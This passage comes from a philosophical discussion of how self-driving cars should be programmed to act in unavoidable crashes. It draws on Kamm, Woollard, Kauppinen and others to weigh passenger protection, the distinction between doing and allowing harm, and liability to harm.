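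A more radical response would be to discount judgements about particular cases altogether, Kamm's as well as the public's, and to program cars by more general moral judgements. These might be less sensitive to the order of the questions or the layout of the tracks. But Kamm told Voorhoeve that we do not really understand what it means to believe a principle until we have considered various cases it might apply to. Equal treatment, for example, is compatible with several different crash rules, and somebody has to consider a particular crash to see that the rules differ and to decide which is fair.

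General principles and case judgements can also conflict. In one of Thomson's cases, the side track loops back towards the five people, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man and stops. Turning it seems to violate the principle against using people merely as means, yet Thomson and Kamm judge it permissible. Kamm therefore looks for a more complicated principle and suggests that turning the trolley only because it will hit someone differs from using him merely as a means. Norcross reports that another critic, Henry Richardson, thinks turning the trolley is wrong in this case and that Kamm could have kept a much simpler principle if she had agreed.

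A programmer might reasonably give little weight to a verdict like this one, which depends on a fine causal distinction and divides people who have thought hard about it. She would have less reason to doubt the judgement that social status should not determine whom a car harms. Most people endorse that judgement when asked directly, and it is easier to justify.

### Harris's objection to the surveys

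As Nyholm explains, John Harris criticised the surveys themselves in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), arguing that society should settle matters of life and death through slow, careful moral and legal deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. He also objected to the idea that a car should "target" some people rather than others, because this would let a machine judge who lives and dies, and even "punish" people by condemning them to death.

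His first objection would be decisive against a government that simply copied the Moral Machine results into law. But the survey researchers, Awad and colleagues, ask for less. They write, in a passage Nyholm quotes, that work on the ethics of AI must be "at least cognizant of public morality", and a legislature or ethics commission can know what the public thinks and still deliberate carefully. The German commission seems close to the kind of process Harris wants, and it would not have had to abandon its rule on age if it had seen the Moral Machine results first.

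The second objection applies to the crash rules themselves, however people choose them. It is persuasive against a car programmed to select its victims by age or status, or to treat jaywalking as deserving death. It has less force against a car that always brakes and stays in its lane, because that car does not compare the people it might hit. A harm-minimising car is harder to classify, because it ignores who people are but still counts them, and it may steer towards someone who would otherwise have been safe.

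## Whether a car may favour its passengers

Kamm's 1996 example of a driverless ambulance raises an early version of the question whether a self-driving car may favour its passengers. The ambulance carries dying patients, and the setting that always puts speed first would favour them over any pedestrians in the way.

### Saving, killing and redirecting

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard bases a case on one of Kamm's. A car is taking an injured passenger to hospital when it comes to a pedestrian trapped in its path, with no room to swerve. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will drive over the pedestrian and kill him. Woollard thinks the car must stop.

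She explains that carrying on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it. She illustrates the difference with Bob, who has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. If a boulder is blocking his road, he may not push it down a slope where it will crush Victor. But if the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, Bob does not have to stop and put his car in its path. Victor's death and what Bob would lose by preventing it are the same in both cases.

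The ambulance's patients are in Bob's position. A patient who dies because the ambulance slowed down dies of his illness, whereas a pedestrian hit by the ambulance would have been safe if it had stopped. Someone who accepts a side constraint on killing would therefore find the speed-first setting hard to justify, even if it saved more people than it killed.

Many car dilemmas are different because the car is the danger to its passengers. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a mountain road, and it is heading for a ravine with a healthy passenger inside. It could save her by steering onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. The car would then be killing the pedestrian, not just failing to save them. But this also differs from running over somebody already in the way, because it moves a threat from one person to another.

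Kamm allows redirection in the trolley case. But her Principle of Permissible Harm covers cases where a greater good leads to a lesser harm, and saving one passenger by killing one pedestrian brings about no greater good. The principle better supports a car that steers away from the ravine to save five passengers, killing one pedestrian.

Even then, in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* (2016), Kamm sets limits on redirecting threats. She thinks the person on the side track may send the trolley back, even though it will kill the five. She also thinks some people have a special immunity. For example, a country under attack may not deflect a missile into a neutral country, even if this would kill 20 people there instead of 100 of its own civilians. Someone might argue that pedestrians on a pavement have a similar immunity from traffic. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), Dietmar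 Hübner and Lucie White make a related argument that crash rules should distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not.

Applied to cars, Kamm's principles would rule out protecting passengers regardless of the harm to others, but would allow saving them in some ways. Nyholm's account of her 2020 chapter adds a condition about who is responsible for the danger. He does not attribute to her a general priority for either passengers or pedestrians.

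### Who does the harm when nobody is driving

Lightning can kill someone without violating her rights, so the constraint on doing harm seems to apply only to agents. Massaguer Gómez, in *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Kamm's warning that the trolley problem is not analogous to the problem of moral machines, because there is no conscious decision at the critical moment.

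Woollard considers several ways to find an agent. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a train on its way to rescue five people, with somebody stuck on the track ahead. Quinn thought that a person on board who chooses not to stop the train does harm through it, because she controls the train and intends it to go on. Woollard doubts that intention is necessary. If a driver's car skids towards a pedestrian and he is too frightened to swerve, he does not intend the collision, but we still hold that he does harm because we treat the car as an extension of his body.

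Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. The programmer is not there during the crash, and the passenger may have done nothing except give an address. The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think such machines are more like natural disasters than human agents, but they also think that designing a machine that will kill someone is almost as wrong as killing her yourself. Christian List argues that a car could be a moral agent in its own right, in roughly the way a company can.

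A passenger's claims depend on whether society treats her or the manufacturer as the agent of what her car does. If she is the agent, she kills to save herself when her car swerves into a pedestrian to save her. If the manufacturer is the agent, she is one of two people it might kill, and she can object to being steered into a ravine just as the pedestrian can object to being hit.

### Acting for the owner

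One argument for favouring passengers is that a car should act for its owner, as a lawyer acts for a client. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. Surveys had found that people want their own cars to protect them, so he may have expected buyers to approve. Nyholm describes the outcry that followed, after which von Hugo said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided to program its cars this way.

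Von Hugo's own argument was about certainty rather than loyalty. "Save the one in the car," he said, if that is the one death you know you can prevent. This is reasonable in such cases, but it does not justify a general rule of protecting passengers. In an invented example, hitting a wall would certainly kill the passenger, while a pedestrian in the road has a 40 per cent chance of jumping clear. Staying on course would cause 0.6 expected deaths and hitting the wall would cause 1, so a harm-minimising car would also protect its passenger. With two pedestrians, each with the same chance of escape, staying on course would cause 1.2 expected deaths. Only a passenger-protecting car would then stay on course, and von Hugo's argument does not justify that choice.

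Loyalty does not justify it either. A bodyguard may stand between her client and a gunman, but she may not pull a stranger into the line of fire. Her client cannot authorise her to do this, because he has no right to do it himself. The injured passenger in Woollard's case may not drive over the pedestrian herself, so she cannot authorise a car to do so. A manufacturer can still favour its customers by selling them better airbags, which protect them without making anyone else less safe.

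The argument also supports favouring the wrong people in many cases, because a company usually owns a driverless taxi and the passenger may be a stranger who has just booked it.

### How much a person must give up

A person does not have to make every sacrifice that would avoid harming others. In *Rights and Their Limits*, Kamm works out what the right not to be harmed includes partly by considering which sacrifices people must make. If a driver may sometimes save her own life even when this harms someone else, perhaps her car may do the same for her.

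In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen tests this idea with a careful driver called Sherry. Her well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can let it hit him or steer into a ravine, probably killing herself. Kauppinen thinks morality might be too demanding if it required her to choose the ravine, though he leaves the question open. He is more confident that if the car were heading for the ravine, it would be wrong for her to save herself by steering into Peter.

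Even if Sherry may save herself, it does not follow that a programmer may do it for her. Kauppinen argues that any such permission belongs to the person whose life is at stake. The programmer is, or should be, a third party, and she sacrifices nothing by programming the car to drive into the ravine. He also rejects letting users choose their own crash settings, except when they want to sacrifice themselves. It may be too much to ask someone to accept almost certain death to save a stranger, but a user who accepts an impartial setting takes on only a tiny risk of dying.

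Before any crash, Peter also faces only a tiny chance of dying, so Kauppinen could just as easily say that accepting the risk is not too demanding for sunbathers. The size of the risk shows that either group could reasonably bear it, but we need another reason to decide which group should.

Woollard thinks the passenger's position changes more fundamentally when nobody is driving. She adapts Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. In her version, the car can prevent the deaths only by moving into the motorcycle's path with a passenger inside. It seems too demanding to require the passenger to sacrifice herself, but Woollard points out that she isn't being asked to do anything, because the car would carry her there.

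The passenger's objection must therefore be that someone else is putting her in danger. Woollard compares this to a version of the footbridge case in which the man is inside a heavy metal sphere whose weight would stop the trolley. A car that drives its passenger into the path of someone else's crash treats her much like the man in the sphere, so she has a strong complaint. Her complaint seems weaker when her own car is about to hit a pedestrian, because stopping the car or turning it away would prevent it from killing him, and would not use her as a shield against a danger from elsewhere.

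### Whether a rule could improve everyone's chances

A different argument is that if a rule favouring passengers improves everyone's chances of survival, nobody seems to have a reason to object to it before anyone knows who will be in a crash.

Suppose a city has a million people who all spend equal time in cars and on foot. Each year there are ten crashes in which a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Passenger-protecting cars would kill 20 people and harm-minimising cars would kill 10. Residents who care only about their own survival should want harm-minimising cars, because these would halve their risk of dying in such a crash. If each crash involved one passenger and one pedestrian, both rules would cause 10 deaths and the residents would have no reason to prefer either. The argument supports passenger protection only if protecting passengers saves lives overall.

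It might do so by persuading more people to use the cars. In a second invented example, 40 people would die on the city's roads each year with passenger-protecting cars, 16 in cars and 24 on foot. If the city allowed only harm-minimising cars, many residents would keep driving themselves, and 52 people would die, 32 in cars and 20 on foot. Residents who ride as much as they walk would be safer with passenger-protecting cars.

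Now suppose that a fifth of the residents never ride in a car, while everyone is equally likely to be hit on foot. The annual risks, in deaths per million people, would be:

| Group | Passenger-protecting cars | Harm-minimising cars |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all ride and walk equally | 40 | 52 |
| People who ride, if a fifth never do | 44 | 60 |
| People who never ride | 24 | 20 |

The same 12 lives are saved, but the people who never ride are now less safe. They include people who cannot afford a car, and under the rule they face extra danger for a benefit they will not receive.

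A defender of passenger protection could compare both rules with today's traffic. If human drivers now kill 30 pedestrians a year in this city, passenger-protecting cars would benefit even the people who never ride, because their risk would fall from 30 in a million to 24. Those people could reply that the other rule would reduce it to 20. Whether passenger protection is in everyone's interest depends on what it is compared with, and the argument leaves open which comparison is right.

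Kamm also doubts that benefiting everyone beforehand is enough to justify a killing. She was responding to Guido Pincione, who had suggested that a bystander may turn the trolley partly because a policy of turning it gives each person the best chance of survival before anyone knows which track they will be on. In her counterexample, a trolley is heading towards eight people, and we can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person or onto an empty road. If we use the road, the trolley will block our only route to five other people, who will then die from a different threat. Kamm thinks we should block the road and let the five die rather than kill the one.

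If the 14 people did not know which of them would be where, each would have a 1 in 14 chance of dying under a policy of killing the one, and a 5 in 14 chance under a policy of blocking the road. Everyone would prefer the first policy, yet Kamm judges it wrong. She thinks we may redirect a threat from people towards someone else, but not to protect our means of saving people. Someone who disagrees with this judgement could keep Pincione's condition. But for Kamm, an argument from everyone's interests would not be enough to defend the speed-first ambulance.

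Kamm also does not think a policy must always benefit everyone. In another of her cases, five people will die unless we take five dollars from a rich man's wallet, and she thinks we may take it even if we know that he will never need such help himself. So people who never ride cannot reject a crash rule just because they get nothing from it. They have to object that it burdens them too much, and a greater risk of death is a much more serious burden than losing five dollars.

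In *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), Berkey argues that manufacturers should distribute risk fairly while self-driving and human-driven cars share the roads. This is a reason to look at each row of the table as well as the total. A manufacturer that makes its customers safer by endangering people who have not bought its cars may be acting unfairly even if fewer people die. Berkey adds that machine learning makes the programmer's task more complicated but does not change its basic ethics, because the values that should guide explicit rules should also, as far as possible, guide cars that learn their behaviour.

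### Liability to harm

Nobody in the cases so far has been at fault. Someone who is responsible for a danger may be liable to harm, which means that she has a weaker complaint than others if the harm falls on her, even if she doesn't deserve it. Nyholm reports that Kamm thinks some people in a real crash may be more liable than others, a possibility that trolley cases leave out.

Kauppinen makes the same point and develops it into a theory. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not turn, even though three people may die instead of one, because the students created the danger and Sven did not. He contrasts them with three marathon runners who have followed misleading signs onto an open road. They could not have known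 about the traffic, so they are not liable, and the driver should minimise harm by steering towards the one person.

On this account, a person is liable if she could have known that her action risked creating such a situation, could have done something else without unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. Anyone who can shift the risk should normally shift it from people who are not liable to people who are.

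Kauppinen then applies this to passengers. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good condition, but it goes out of control and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take him into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine, knowing it might endanger someone. The programmer should therefore make the car put more of the risk on him. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering Jerry rather than Janey.

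This goes well beyond what Nyholm attributes to Kamm. One can agree with her that a reckless person may be more liable than a careful one without thinking that Jerry is liable just because he went for a drive. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and is unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck excuses Jerry from blame, but does not make it fair for Janey to bear the consequences of his choice.

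Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but suspects that it sometimes matters indirectly. If a conventional car is heading for a bystander, it may also matter that the driver would count as killing him. With a driverless car, we may treat the passenger as doing what the car does partly because we hold her responsible for the risk. Kauppinen's principle would then not be a complete alternative to the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

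The hospital car gives another reason to keep both liability and the constraint on killing. Kauppinen accepts that a driver is probably not liable at all if nobody else can get a heart attack victim to hospital, because too much would be lost by staying at home. The same should be true of a dying passenger. If neither she nor the pedestrian is liable, liability cannot explain why the car must stop for him, but the constraint on killing can.

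His conditions also apply differently to different passengers. A child in the back seat did not choose to travel, and a disabled person may have no other way to get to work. Neither seems liable in the way Jerry is, but a simple rule against favouring passengers would treat all three alike. If the car is safer than a human driver, someone who gives up driving to use it has reduced the danger to pedestrians, and it would be odd if she had to accept a greater share of the remaining risk than she did before. Kauppinen can answer that she should have accepted that share as a driver too.

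Cars would also need to recognise who is liable. Kauppinen thought that no car of the near future could tell reckless pedestrians from unlucky ones in real time. Cars may now be able to recognise a marathon runner, but they would still have very little time to work out why someone was in the road. He suggested that human drivers might take over where there are many pedestrians. Driverless taxis have no human driver who could do this, and he accepted that it would probably cause more accidents overall.
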